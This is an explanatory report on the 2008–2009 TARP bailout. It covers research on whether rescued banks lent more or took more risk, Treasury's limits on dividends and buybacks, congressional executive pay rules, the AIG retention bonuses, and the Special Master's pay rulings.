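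Li and Lin probably conflict less than they seem to, because a local lender in Ohio and a Wall Street bank arranging credit for a listed company are in rather different businesses. Berger and Roman (2017), in *Did Saving Wall Street Really Save Main Street?*, also found that TARP had local benefits, increasing job creation and reducing business and personal bankruptcies, mainly through more lending on commercial property. Li likewise found that commercial property loans grew the most of any type. Ordinary business loans grew the least, which may help explain why Cole, in a study reported by Fortune, found that TARP banks cut small-business lending more than other banks did.

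Many smaller banks probably lent more than they otherwise would have, even though they weren't ordered to, while the largest banks probably did not. A lending requirement would therefore have mattered most at the 17 large banks that received about 80% of the money. Treasury also had the most influence over these banks in October 2008.

### Did they take more risk?

*Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) compares banks that regulators approved for TARP with banks they turned down. This is a better comparison than most because both groups wanted the money. Treasury did not publish the names of rejected applicants, so Duchin and Sosyura identified them by searching company filings and telephoning banks. Their main sample covers 521 listed firms, of which 416 applied and 329 won approval. It excludes the 17 largest, but adding them back made little difference.

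They then compared different banks' decisions on individual mortgage applications from the same small neighbourhood between 2006 and 2010. Approved banks did not lend significantly more than rejected ones. But their approval rate for riskier applications, from people who wanted to borrow a lot relative to their income, rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with that of rejected banks. Approved banks also shifted their corporate lending towards riskier companies. Their holdings of risky securities grew by 6.8% relative to those of rejected banks, while their safer holdings shrank by 11.2%.

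Regulators' capital ratios did not reveal the change, because the rules sorted assets into broad classes and most of the shift happened within those classes. Banks generally needed the same capital for a $200,000 mortgage whether the borrower earned $150,000 a year or $60,000. Approved banks therefore looked safer, because their ratio of capital to assets rose 13.6% relative to rejected banks. But their risk of default, estimated from the size and volatility of their earnings, rose 21.4%. The journal version, *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (2014), reaches the same conclusion.

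Duchin and Sosyura found that risk-taking rose by a similar amount at banks that won approval but never took the money, and so never came under TARP's conditions. This suggests that the government had not pushed the banks it funded into risky lending. Risk-taking also changed little at other banks after they repaid. Duchin and Sosyura think the most likely cause is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. Banks could infer from approval that the government considered them worth saving, whether or not they took the money. If they are right, TARP's limits on pay and dividends did little to restrain risk-taking.

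The comparison has a weakness, however. The share of risky mortgages rose at approved banks but fell at rejected ones, so some of the gap reflects rejected banks becoming more cautious, which they had good reason to do after failing to get government help. The study controls for regulators' formal disciplinary orders but cannot capture every informal warning.

Li found no sign that TARP banks' loans were worse. Over two years, that study tracked loans on which borrowers had stopped paying, at thousands of mostly small banks, while Duchin and Sosyura looked mainly at the features of new loans at listed banks. A risky loan can take longer than two years to go bad, and many never do. The evidence on risk is also less settled than these figures suggest. An early version of one study of business loans, *Did Bank Borrowers Benefit from the TARP Program?*, found that TARP banks had improved their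 terms mainly for safer borrowers, but the published version, *Do Business Borrowers Benefit from Bank Bailouts?*, found that riskier borrowers gained more. Research by Del Viva and colleagues, described in Esade's *Risky business*, covers 1980 to 2014 and supports Duchin and Sosyura, finding that bailouts encourage the rescued banks to gamble.

Berger and Roman (2015), in *Did TARP Banks Get Competitive Advantages?*, found that TARP recipients gained market share and market power, probably because customers saw them as safer. Almost all of the gain went to banks that repaid early, which kept the reputation for safety and stopped paying for the capital.

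### Dividends and buybacks

Treasury was stricter about payments to shareholders. For three years, a bank needed Treasury's consent to raise its common dividend, though it could keep paying the existing one. Indiana Community (2008), a filing by a bank that received about $22 million, gives a limit of 12 cents a share per quarter. Santa Lucia (2008) gives a limit of 25 cents for a smaller Californian bank, with a cut-off date of 19 December, the day of its deal, instead of the usual 14 October.

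Because the limit was tied to a past dividend, a bank that cut its payout could later return to the old level without asking the U.S. Treasury. The limit also applied to each share, so a bank that sold new shares could pay out more in total. Banks without listed shares were restricted for longer. They needed the Treasury's consent for any dividend increase during the first three years, and for increases of more than 3% a year until the tenth. Their contract also barred them from using a share split to raise the dividend. Otherwise, a bank could have doubled its payout by splitting each share in two and continuing to pay 12 cents on each.

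With a few exceptions, banks needed Treasury's consent for buybacks of any size. It made sense to treat buybacks more strictly than dividends, because shareholders depend on a regular dividend and are alarmed if it stops, but few would see it as a bad sign if a bank didn't buy back shares during a banking crisis. The restriction also covered trust preferred securities, a mixture of debt and preferred stock that many banks had sold to investors. Otherwise a bank could have used Treasury's capital to repay those investors.

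Within a week of the dividend clause's announcement, the Harvard economists Scharfstein and Stein (2008) argued in *This Bailout Doesn't Pay Dividends* that Treasury should have banned common dividends altogether. According to Harvard Magazine's *Bailout*, they estimated that the nine banks would pay their shareholders about $25 billion a year after receiving $125 billion from the government to build up their capital. The government's rescue of the carmaker Chrysler offered a precedent, since the company paid no common dividends from 1980 to 1983.

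Dividends could use up most of a bank's TARP money within a few years. Suppose a bank with 10 million shares takes $24 million from Treasury and pays the same dividend as Indiana Community, 12 cents a share each quarter. It can pay its shareholders $4.8 million a year without consent, which is a fifth of the investment, the same proportion as in Scharfstein and Stein's estimate. It also owes Treasury $1.2 million a year. If the bank only breaks even for three years, it pays $14.4 million to its shareholders and $3.6 million to Treasury, leaving $6 million of the new capital.

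A profitable bank that paid the dividend out of its earnings would have kept Treasury's capital intact but ended up with less capital than if it had kept the earnings. In late 2008, few banks could count on three years of profits. Each dividend also reduced the bank's common equity, which investors trusted more than the preferred stock Treasury was adding. Acharya, Gujral and colleagues criticize bank dividends during the crisis more broadly, arguing that lenders are supposed to be paid before shareholders and that a bank paying dividends shortly before large losses reverses that order.

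The designers defended the lack of a ban by arguing that one would have deterred banks from joining. This argument is stronger for the smaller banks than for the first nine. A ban would also have made it harder for banks to sell new shares, which Treasury wanted them to do.

Less cash left the banks than Scharfstein and Stein had feared. Although neither was required to, JPMorgan Chase cut its quarterly dividend from 38 cents to 5 cents in February 2009, and Wells Fargo made a similar cut in March.

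Treasury nearly banned common dividends when it had more bargaining power. Citigroup's second rescue, in November 2008, limited its common dividend to one cent a share per quarter for three years unless the government agreed to more, and Bank of America accepted the same limit in January 2009. Under that rule, the bank with 10 million shares could have paid its shareholders $400,000 a year instead of $4.8 million.

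## What limits did Congress set on pay, and why could AIG still pay bonuses?

Treasury's contract limited dividends and buybacks, but Congress limited pay by law and revised those limits less than five months later. The first version, in October 2008, covered five executives at each bank and had little effect on what they earned. The second, in February 2009, banned most bonuses for the best-paid staff. Neither version capped salaries or prevented the most notorious bonuses of the crisis, the about $168 million that AIG paid in March 2009 to the unit whose losses had nearly bankrupted it. AIG had promised the money a year earlier, and the February law exempted existing contracts.

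### The first limits, October 2008

Section 111 of EESA applied to a bank's chief executive, its chief financial officer and its three other best-paid executive officers. Treasury turned it into four rules for the Capital Purchase Program. The Treasury Department's *TARP Standards for Compensation and Corporate Governance* (2009) describes these rules and the stricter ones that replaced them.

- **Risk:** within 90 days, and then every year, the board's pay committee had to review the executives' bonus plans with the bank's senior risk officers. It then had to certify that it had done so.
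- **Clawback:** the bank had to be able to recover a bonus if it had based the bonus on seriously inaccurate accounts or other measures of performance.
- **Severance:** the bank could not give a departing executive a "golden parachute" worth three or more times a base amount of pay. An executive with a base of $1 million could still leave with $2.9 million.
- **Tax:** the bank could not deduct more than $500,000 of each executive's pay from its taxable profits.

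The tax rule made high pay more expensive without forbidding it. If a bank paid an executive $2.5 million, it could not deduct $2 million of that. At the 35% corporate tax rate of the time, this added $700,000 to its tax bill. A bank that was losing money had no tax to pay that year, so losing the deduction would have had little immediate effect.

Each bank also judged for itself whether its bonuses encouraged too much risk. One bank hired a consultant, who concluded that its bonuses did not.

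### A cap that never took effect

Anger over pay grew when banks announced their bonuses for 2008. Merrill Lynch paid $3.6 billion, despite losses so large that Bank of America had considered abandoning its purchase of the firm. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Executive Compensation Restrictions in the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2011) cites these bonuses among the revelations that led Congress to act.

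Before Congress acted, the Obama administration's Treasury proposed on 4 February 2009 to limit senior executives to $500,000 a year at any firm that took exceptional assistance. The firm could add restricted stock, which executives could not sell or fully own until they met certain conditions, including the firm's repayment of the government. Firms in ordinary programmes could waive the cap by disclosing what they paid and, if asked, giving shareholders a non-binding vote.

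The proposed $500,000 cap was weaker than it sounded, because it did not apply to investments Treasury had already made or programmes it had already announced. Every bank in the Capital Purchase Program would have escaped it. Within two weeks, Congress superseded the proposal by passing ARRA, whose limits did apply to banks that had already signed. Treasury left the cap out of the detailed rules it published in June. The $500,000 figure remained in use mainly at the firms with exceptional assistance, where the Special Master automatically approved pay up to that amount, plus long-term restricted stock.

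### The February 2009 rewrite

ARRA banned bonuses, retention awards and other incentive pay for a bank's best-paid employees. The number of people covered depended on how much TARP money the bank had.

| TARP money | Employees who could not receive a bonus |
|---|---|
| Less than $25 million | The best-paid employee |
| $25 million to just under $250 million | At least the five best-paid employees |
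| $250 million to just under $500 million | The five senior executives and at least the next ten best-paid employees |
| $500 million or more | The five senior executives and at least the next 20 best-paid employees |

These employees did not have to be managers, so at a large bank the ban could cover a highly paid trader. At most community banks it probably covered one person. For example, a bank with $800 million of risk-weighted assets could take no more than $24 million under the usual 3% limit, which put it in the lowest band.

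Congress also tightened the older rules by banning severance payments of any size to a bank's five senior executives and its next five highest-paid employees. Banks could still provide pay and benefits already earned. Treasury extended the ban to payments triggered by a takeover. It also treated severance as paid on the day the person left, so that a bank could not avoid the ban by promising to pay after it had repaid the government.

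The clawback now covered the five senior executives and the next 20 employees. The clawback in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was much narrower. It applied only to a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer, and only after misconduct had led the company to restate its accounts. Under the TARP rule, if a bank paid a bonus for signing up 10,000 customers and later found that half of them did not exist, it had to be able to take the bonus back, whether or not anyone had done anything wrong. The rule mattered most at small banks, where most of the 25 people could still receive bonuses.

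Congress also gave shareholders an annual vote on executives' pay, but the board could ignore the result. The board had to adopt a policy on luxury spending, such as parties, office renovations and private aircraft, but Congress set no limit on what the policy could allow. In June, Treasury banned "gross-ups", in which a company pays the tax an executive owes on pay or perks, and made banks disclose perks worth more than $25,000. A bank's chief executive and chief financial officer had to certify each year that the bank was complying with the law.

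### One third in stock, and no limit on salary

ARRA let banks give restricted stock to employees covered by the bonus ban. The stock could make up no more than one third of a person's total pay for the year, and it could not fully vest until the bank had repaid Treasury. Because total pay includes the stock, the limit equals half of the person's other pay. An executive with a $1 million salary could receive up to $500,000 of stock, for total pay of $1.5 million.

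However, the bank could set the salary at whatever level it liked, because neither EESA nor ARRA directly limited base pay (SIGTARP, 2009). Suppose an executive had been earning a $1 million salary and a $5 million bonus each year. If the salary stayed the same, the new law would cut the total from $6 million to $1.5 million. But the bank could raise the salary to $4 million, add $2 million of restricted stock, and still pay $6 million. The guaranteed part of the executive's pay would rise from one sixth to two thirds.

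Some banks raised salaries sharply. In 2009 Wells Fargo increased its chief executive's base salary by $4.7 million, or 537%, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel. The panel also quotes a study in which the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large shareholders, found that the new rules had made pay less dependent on performance. Congress is unlikely to have wanted that, but a large guaranteed salary gives an executive less reason to gamble than a large bonus does, and discouraging excessive risk was one of the law's aims.

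Treasury saw another way around the ban, because it identified the best-paid employees by their pay the year before. A trader who made $10 million in 2008 would be covered in 2009, but after a year on a modest salary might drop off the list and be able to collect a bonus in 2010. Treasury asked the public how to prevent this. It also reserved the right to treat a later pay rise or grant of stock options as a bonus if a bank used it to replace a bonus it could not pay the year before. Few banks would have needed this workaround, because salaries were not limited.

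### How AIG's payments escaped the rules

AIG Financial Products, a small unit of the insurer, traded derivatives. It had sold credit default swaps, which work much like insurance against a bond default. Its swaps on pools of mortgage and other debt accounted for about $19 billion of the nearly $25 billion that AIG lost in the third quarter of 2008, according to SIGTARP's *Extent of Federal Agencies' Oversight of AIG Compensation Varied* (2009).

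AIG had promised the unit's staff retention payments well before the government rescued the company. Their usual pay depended on the unit's results, and by late 2007 it was clear that losses on the swaps would wipe out much of that pay. AIG created a retention plan that December and offered it to employees in writing in early 2008. The awards came to about $475 million over two years, and the main condition for collecting them was staying at the company.

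AIG paid nearly $69 million of the bonuses in December 2008 and about $168 million on 13 March 2009, though news reports usually put the March figure at $165 million. The money went to around 400 people. The March payments averaged just over $400,000, or two and a half times salary, and ranged from $700 for a file administrator to more than $4 million for an executive vice president.

None of the government's pay limits covered the bonuses AIG paid in March 2009. The Federal Reserve's credit line of September 2008 did not directly restrict pay. Treasury did restrict pay when it invested $40 billion in November, listing about 70 people instead of the usual five executives. Some had left by the time of the agreement, and 57 signed. But Treasury had chosen people by their seniority in AIG as a whole, and none of the 57 received the March payments.

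That left ARRA, which would have banned retention awards for at least AIG's 25 best-paid employees. But it exempted any bonus that a bank or other recipient owed under a written contract signed by 11 February 2009, provided Treasury judged the contract valid. The cut-off date was the day after the Senate first passed the bill. Senator Christopher Dodd, who had written the Senate's version of the pay limits, told CNN on 18 March that he had reluctantly agreed to the exemption at the request of administration officials. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner confirmed the next day that his staff had raised the issue, because they feared that a ban on existing contracts would not survive a legal challenge.

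The officials who asked for the exemption probably did not know that it would let AIG pay its March bonuses. SIGTARP found no sign that senior Treasury officials knew the details of those payments until 28 February, eleven days after ARRA became law. Many people suspected that Treasury had been protecting AIG, but the dates suggest that it was keeping the promise in its 4 February guidance not to change existing deals.

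### Who knew about the payments

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had known about AIG's retention plan for months. At the end of September 2008, AIG explained the plan to some New York Fed officials and said staff could expect more than $200 million in each of two years. A wider group learned the amounts on 11 November, when New York Fed officials attended a meeting of AIG's pay committee.

These officials wanted AIG to be able to repay its loan, and they wanted the traders to stay and wind down the deals they had made. They worried mainly that the plan might tempt traders to protect their own pay by putting off selling assets at a loss. AIG assured them that the plan limited the effect of such losses, and the officials did not see the size of the awards as a pressing problem.

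Treasury knew much less. When its officials negotiated the November investment, they concentrated on which executives to restrict and did not review AIG's pay as a whole. A full review would have been difficult because AIG had about 630 separate pay plans and 60 payroll systems, and even its head office did not have a complete picture. But the New York Fed had already hired accountants to untangle the plans, and Treasury did not ask for their findings.

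On 28 February 2009 the New York Fed emailed a Treasury lawyer the amounts and dates of the payments, warning that they "will not be easy for Treasury and the Fed to defend". A Treasury official later told SIGTARP that the email had not raised any concerns. Geithner had run the New York Fed until January, but SIGTARP found no evidence that he knew the amounts or timing before 10 March, three days before AIG paid. In an interview for Central Banking's *Barofsky*, Neil Barofsky, the head of SIGTARP, said there had been "virtually none" of the oversight Treasury should have carried out.

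Because of the delay, Treasury missed its best chance to bargain. AIG still needed government money, and in March Treasury committed up to $30 billion more. SIGTARP thought this might have given Treasury a way to force AIG to renegotiate the awards. Instead, the agreement Treasury and AIG signed on 17 April required AIG to repay $165 million over five years to make up for the March payments. The employees paid none of this. The government owned about 80% of AIG, so taxpayers in effect bore most of the cost. The agreement bound AIG to the pay rules that Treasury issued in June, but it did not address the $198 million that AIG still owed the unit's staff in March 2010.

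### The 90% tax

The news broke over the weekend of 14 March, and on 19 March the House voted 328 to 93 for a 90% tax on bonuses at any firm with more than $5 billion of TARP money. According to *Implications of the AIG Bonus Imbroglio* (2009), a client memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the tax would have applied to bonuses paid since 1 January 2009, but only to the part that took a person's income above $250,000. Someone with a $150,000 salary and a $400,000 bonus would have owed $270,000, which is 90% of the $300,000 above that threshold. Anyone who returned the bonus by the end of the year would have owed nothing.

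A Senate bill would have split the tax between employee and employer, charging each 35% on top of ordinary income tax. It was also much broader, covering firms with more than $100 million of federal money and every retention bonus, regardless of the employee's income.

Neither tax became law. President Obama said he did not want to use the tax code to punish people or pass laws aimed at a handful of individuals. The Senate never voted on the House's proposal. It later replaced the bill's entire text, and the bill became law in August 2010 as a package of aid for schools and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

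In response to public anger, AIG asked everyone who had received more than $100,000 to return half. Employees pledged about $45 million, but by the end of August they had returned just over $19 million, or 11% of what AIG had paid in March. Some who had made pledges no longer worked there. Others were waiting to hear how much of the 2010 payment they would get, because the Special Master had informally told AIG to reduce it.

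### Should the government have honoured the contracts?

AIG's outside lawyers concluded that the company had to pay the bonuses, and the lawyers Treasury consulted said the awards appeared to be binding. Geithner then asked the Justice Department whether the government could recover the money. The department replied on 27 March that the alternatives to paying were unlikely to have much legal merit.

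AIG also argued that it needed the staff. In June 2009 the unit still had to wind down derivatives with a face value of about $1.3 trillion, and the people who had made the deals understood them best. A loss of 0.02% on that sum would have been $260 million, more than the March payments, and taxpayers would have borne most of it.

This is a good argument for paying the traders who were handling the most difficult deals, but AIG had offered awards to everyone in the unit, including $7,700 to a kitchen assistant. Awards that small were trivial, but the large ones to people who left are harder to excuse. Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, reported that 11 of the people who received $1 million or more had already left the company.

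Critics answered the legal argument by saying that without the rescue, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its employees would have had to claim their pay alongside its other creditors. Another House bill followed this reasoning and would have let the US Attorney General sue to recover pay from firms that would have been insolvent without government money. Cleary Gottlieb, which opposed all of these bills, accepted that the comparison with bankruptcy was arguably relevant. But it replied that bankruptcy courts decide case by case which contracts to keep, and often let companies offer staff new retention pay. Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman, complained to The Washington Times (2009) that there had been a "political bankruptcy" without a bankruptcy judge.

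Cleary Gottlieb also pointed out that many TARP recipients had never been close to insolvency. This is a convincing objection to the House tax, which would have taxed ordinary employees at banks that Treasury had pressed to take the money, but it doesn't justify AIG's bonuses.

Many members of Congress cared less about contracts than about whether the public would put up with the rescue. Dodd had argued in February that strict pay limits were needed to convince people that the programme served their interests. Elijah Cummings, a Democratic congressman, said that firms seeking government money should understand that "they have to live by new rules, or don't come at all." A government that has lost public support may also be unable to pay for the next rescue. But firms have to trust the government too, and Cleary Gottlieb warned that if Congress kept changing the terms, banks would rush to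 repay and avoid future programmes.

Treasury could have respected the contracts and still pushed for lower payments, because a contract does not stop anyone from asking employees to accept less. In November 2008, Treasury could have made its $40 billion conditional on AIG's trying to renegotiate the awards. The next month, the government announced loans to General Motors and Chrysler whose terms included targets for cutting the pay of unionised workers, who also had contracts.

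AIG's staff might have refused to accept smaller bonuses, betting that the government would not let the company fail over them. AIG executives told SIGTARP that before the payments they had not thought negotiation was possible, because of the contracts and the need to keep staff. They said negotiation became more realistic once the public was furious and Congress was threatening to tax the bonuses. At least some employees would probably have accepted less if Treasury had applied pressure before they were paid.

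### Did banks comply, and did executives leave?

Most banks said they were following the rules. In its February 2009 letter to 364 recipients, SIGTARP had asked about pay as well as how they had used their money. In August SIGTARP reported that 288 said they were complying with the clawback rule and 296 with the limit on severance. The rest did not address these rules. All 52 institutions that had reached the 90-day deadline for reviewing the risks of their bonus plans said they had completed the review.

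These figures are weak evidence because SIGTARP did not check the answers, and fewer than one in five recipients sent documents showing that they had limited severance. The answers also concern the October 2008 rules, which were easy to follow. ARRA became law after the letters had gone out, but nearly half of the recipients volunteered that they would comply with it.

Treasury was slow to check compliance with the stricter rules. Its Office of Internal Review, which was responsible for these checks, had not examined compliance with the pay limits by the end of June 2010, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel. At ordinary banks, the office mainly checked that the annual certificates were complete.

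One bank that had joined TARP in January 2009 complained that it had agreed to "set standards and restrictions", but that new ones then appeared almost daily. Other banks said they might return the money, partly because they feared losing their best people to rivals that had no limits on pay.

It is hard to tell whether that fear was justified. One major bank told SIGTARP that it had lost five top executives because of the restrictions, and AIG reported hundreds of resignations. Both had an interest in blaming the pay rules, and AIG also attributed the resignations to lost business and damage to its reputation.

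The Congressional Oversight Panel obtained better figures from the Special Master's office. At the seven companies with exceptional assistance, 40 of the 175 best-paid employees, nearly a quarter, left between 1 January and 22 October 2009, before the Special Master had ruled on their pay. Another 17 left over the next few months. Some may have left because their companies had just needed enormous rescues, since many executives leave failing companies whatever the pay rules. A fairer test would compare turnover at ordinary TARP banks with turnover at similar banks that never took the money, but Treasury had published no figures for the TARP banks when the panel reported in February 2011.

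## What did the Special Master for executive pay decide?

The Special Master, a Treasury official, ruled individually on the pay of top employees at the seven firms that received exceptional assistance. Treasury created the post in June 2009 and appointed Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for September 11 victims. Feinberg's first rulings, in October, cut the best-paid employees' total pay by 55% on average and replaced much of their cash with stock they could not sell for years. He still approved many packages worth millions of dollars, and auditors later criticised him and his successor for making too many exceptions to the office's own guidelines.

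### The office's powers

The seven firms were AIG, Bank of America, Citigroup, General Motors, Chrysler and two car finance companies, GMAC (later renamed Ally) and Chrysler Financial. Each needed Feinberg's approval for everything it paid its 25 best-paid employees. For the next 75, he ruled only on the structure of their pay, meaning the mix of cash and stock and when they could collect it. Feinberg (2010), in *Final Report of Special Master Kenneth R. Feinberg*, says he had a staff of about twelve and 60 days to rule after a firm submitted its proposals. The Treasury Secretary could dismiss him at any time without giving a reason.

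Feinberg could not cancel payments under the older contracts that ARRA had exempted, but he could take them into account when deciding how much new pay to allow.

Feinberg had to reject any pay that was "contrary to the public interest", which Treasury defined through six principles. Pay should not reward excessive risk, and it should help the firm compete and repay taxpayers. It should strike a suitable balance between cash and stock, depend partly on performance, match pay at similar firms and reflect what each employee contributed. These aims often conflict. An executive who could speed up repayment might refuse to work for a sum the public would consider reasonable. Treasury let Feinberg decide which principle mattered most in each case.

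He turned the principles into a few working rules for the top 25:

- Total pay should be around the 50th percentile for similar jobs at similar firms, so that about half of comparable people earned more.
- Cash salary should not exceed $500,000 without good cause.
- Any further salary should be in stock, which the employee could sell in three equal parts after two, three and four years. Each date moved forward by a year if the firm repaid its TARP money.
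- To earn an incentive award, the employee had to meet performance targets and stay for three years, and could collect a quarter of the award for each quarter of the TARP money that the firm repaid.
- Perks and other extras could not exceed $25,000, and firms could not offer severance pay.

Feinberg also made some firms ban employees from hedging their stock, since an executive who bets against the company's shares no longer loses when they fall.

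### Salary paid in stock

Salary stock, which is stock paid as salary, let Feinberg limit cash pay while complying with ARRA. In that law, Congress had capped incentive pay at one third of an employee's total pay, so at least two thirds had to be salary. If a job usually paid $4.5 million and $1.5 million of that was incentive pay, the other $3 million would be salary, and without salary stock the firm would have to pay all of it in cash. Feinberg could instead approve $500,000 in cash and $2.5 million in stock, which would be worth only $1.25 million if the share price halved before the employee could sell.

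Kevin Murphy, a finance professor who advised Feinberg, questioned whether Congress had intended this. Salary stock also remained guaranteed pay, because employees kept it no matter how badly they performed.

The Congressional Oversight Panel had a different worry, that stock in a distressed firm encourages gambling because its price can fall only to zero but can rise without limit. That is true of any share, but the danger is greater when a firm is deep in debt. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and owes $97, so its shares are worth $3. It can take a gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing $10. If it wins, the shares are worth $13. If it loses, they are worth nothing and its creditors lose $7. The gamble more than doubles the average value of the shares, to $6.50, but adds nothing to the expected value of the bank's assets.

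Lucian Bebchuk, Feinberg's other academic adviser, suggested with Holger Spamann that bankers' bonuses should also reflect the interests of bondholders, preferred shareholders and the government. That would have suited firms in which Treasury held preferred stock. Feinberg's office told the panel that it considered only common stock because most companies used it.

The panel also thought four years might be too short. A banker who took large risks in the early 2000s could have sold the stock well before the crash of 2008.

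### The October 2009 rulings

Feinberg issued his first rulings for the top 25 on 22 October 2009. The table shows the results at five of the firms, leaving out two chief executives who took $1 or nothing.

| Firm | People he ruled on individually | Cut in total pay from 2008 | Range of approved packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 13 | 58% | $0.1 million to $10.5 million |
| Bank of America | 13 | 62% | $3.3 million to $9.9 million |
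| Citigroup | 21 | 70% | $0.7 million to $9 million |
| General Motors | 20 | 20% | $0.4 million to $5.4 million |
| GMAC | 22 | 86% | $1.2 million to $8.5 million |

Feinberg ruled individually on 136 of the 175 people at the seven firms, because the rest had left or were leaving. Cash salaries rose for 101 of them and fell for only 15. Before the crisis, Wall Street firms had paid fairly low salaries and large year-end bonuses, which Feinberg's office considered guaranteed in practice. He raised many salaries to help the firms keep their staff but abolished the cash bonuses, so most people's total cash pay fell.

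It is hard to say how much of the fall in pay Feinberg caused. Bank of America had proposed giving one employee $19 million in salary stock alone, but he approved no package there above $9.9 million. At Citigroup, however, he accepted almost all the proposed amounts. The bank had already offered to pay less, though it knew it needed his approval. His main change was to stop employees from selling some of their salary stock immediately. In 2009, his limits on cash salaries affected only the last two months.

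The Special Master made an exception for Chrysler Financial, which was winding down. Long-term stock made little sense there, so he approved the cash salaries it proposed, up to $1.5 million.

### AIG's chief executive and its retention awards

AIG's new chief executive, Robert Benmosche, received the largest package of 2009. On 2 October Feinberg approved $3 million in cash, $4 million in stock that Benmosche could not sell for five years, and up to $3.5 million in incentive pay. The incentive pay was exactly a third of the total, but the cash was six times the usual limit. In the ruling, Feinberg said the package was consistent with the public interest but did not explain how he had weighed the six principles.

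Feinberg was more open with auditors about the pressure he had faced. SIGTARP's *The Special Master's Determinations for Executive Compensation of Companies Receiving Exceptional Assistance* (2012) recounts that senior Treasury officials told him to be careful, because AIG owed a great deal of money and they did not want it to collapse. They considered the pay small compared with the government's investment. Feinberg added that nobody had overruled him.

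For 2009, AIG proposed cash raises of 20% to 129% for one group of top employees and 84% to 550% for another. It resisted paying these employees in AIG stock, which it regarded as essentially worthless. As a compromise, six employees received units tied to the value of four AIG subsidiaries. AIG later asked to use its own common stock instead, and Feinberg agreed in December.

Some of these employees were also due retention awards under the contracts that had caused the uproar in March 2009. AIG's staff declined a request to restructure the awards still to come, so Feinberg reduced their other pay. He froze the salaries of five AIG Financial Products employees who were due awards of up to about $4.7 million each, and gave them no stock. He also demanded that employees who had promised to return their March bonuses do so. In March 2010, after AIG told him they had returned the money, he allowed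 the unit's top staff to receive stock.

He was more generous elsewhere in AIG. Four employees who were due awards of up to $2.4 million also received packages of $4.3 million to $7.1 million. This is hard to reconcile with his strictness towards Financial Products, since a large cash award gives any employee a reason to stay. The most likely explanation is that Treasury thought it needed these four employees to get its money back and that the public was angriest with Financial Products.

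### The review of earlier payments

Congress had also asked Treasury to review what every TARP recipient had paid its 25 best-paid employees between receiving the money and 17 February 2009, when ARRA became law. If Feinberg found a payment contrary to the public interest, he had to try to negotiate its return, but he could not order it.

In March 2010 the Special Master asked 419 firms for information. He excluded anyone who had earned $500,000 a year or less, which reduced the number of executives under review from at least 10,500 to fewer than 1,700. Those who remained had received $2.3 billion. About $1.7 billion of this was in forms that Congress or Treasury later restricted, such as cash bonuses and severance pay. Of that $1.7 billion, 17 large firms had paid $1.6 billion.

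In July 2010 Feinberg announced that none of the payments was contrary to the public interest, so he did not have to seek any money back. He reached this conclusion mainly because the payments had been legal at the time and more than 90% of the $1.7 billion came from firms that had since repaid TARP or changed their pay under his supervision. His office also told the Congressional Oversight Panel that demands for money might have disrupted other firms' repayments.

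Feinberg added that he was not calling the payments appropriate. At a hearing that October, he told the panel that firms had been "taking taxpayer money and feathering their own nest". Damon Silvers, a panel member, suggested that Feinberg had avoided an accurate finding because it would have forced him into negotiations he thought unwise. "You say it well," Feinberg replied, and said he had no authority to force repayment.

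The panel called his distinction between inappropriate payments and payments contrary to the public interest "excessively legalistic", which seems fair. Congress had told him to judge the payments first and then negotiate, but he based his judgment on the poor prospects for negotiation. Still, a tougher finding would probably have recovered little. Of the 17 firms, 11 had already repaid the government and had little reason to cooperate. Treasury would have had more influence in the summer of 2009, when several of the largest firms still needed its approval for their pay.

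Feinberg instead proposed that companies give their boards the power to cut or cancel promised pay in a crisis. By February 2011, only one of the 17, Goldman Sachs, had publicly adopted the idea.

### Were the limits too loose?

The Congressional Oversight Panel's report of February 2011 credited Feinberg with real changes at the seven firms but objected that outsiders could not tell how he had reached his figures, because his published rulings did not explain why the 50th percentile was the right target or how he had chosen the firms for comparison. His office said that its staff had judged the target appropriate from experience and that the process was part art and part science. The panel also doubted that the same rules suited a bank in New York and a carmaker in Detroit, where $500,000 buys much more.

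SIGTARP's January 2012 audit was harsher. It found that the office had approved packages of $5 million or more for 49 people between 2009 and 2011. The office had also allowed cash salaries above $500,000 for 10 people in 2009 and 22 in each of the next two years. SIGTARP could not check whether the office had applied the 50th percentile consistently, because the office had not kept adequate records of the market data.

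Patricia Geoghegan, who succeeded Feinberg in September 2010, relaxed the guidelines further. A year after its first audit, SIGTARP's *Treasury Continues Approving Excessive Pay for Top Executives at Bailed-Out Companies* (2013) examined her 2012 rulings on 69 people at AIG, General Motors and Ally:

- About 63% received more than the 50th percentile, by a combined $37 million.
- 23 people, a third of the total, had cash salaries above $500,000. In 2009 the share had been about 7%.
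- The firms requested raises for 18 people, and Geoghegan approved all of them. One was a $200,000 raise at an Ally subsidiary that filed for bankruptcy weeks later.
- Only about half of the packages included long-term incentive stock, and those of the three chief executives did not.

SIGTARP complained that the office had largely repeated the firms' arguments when it approved raises and high salaries. Geoghegan answered that it would be "utterly normal" for people in these jobs to expect more than $500,000 in cash. In 2012 her office had accepted two of SIGTARP's three recommendations, on justifying exceptions and recording market data, and agreed that the third, on firmer procedures, was important. In 2013 Treasury refused to adopt any of SIGTARP's new recommendations.

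The office's main defence was that it also had to keep the firms able to repay. Feinberg testified that Congress and the administration had made clear that repayment was "the single most important thing" he could achieve. The extra $37 million was less than 0.1% of the $40 billion that Treasury had invested in AIG alone in November 2008, so even a slightly better chance of repayment could have justified the cost. But the same reasoning could be used to justify almost any salary at a firm that owes billions. It also assumes that the extra pay improved the chance of repayment, which the office had not independently tested.

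### Would stricter limits have driven people away?

The firms repeatedly warned that their best people would leave. Feinberg reported that 84% of the executives covered by his 2009 rulings were still in their jobs when he issued the next set. This is only modest evidence that his limits did no harm, because the two sets were five months apart and other jobs were scarce. Feinberg advised his successor to treat such warnings with some scepticism, since in his experience pay restrictions had generally not increased departures or prevented hiring.

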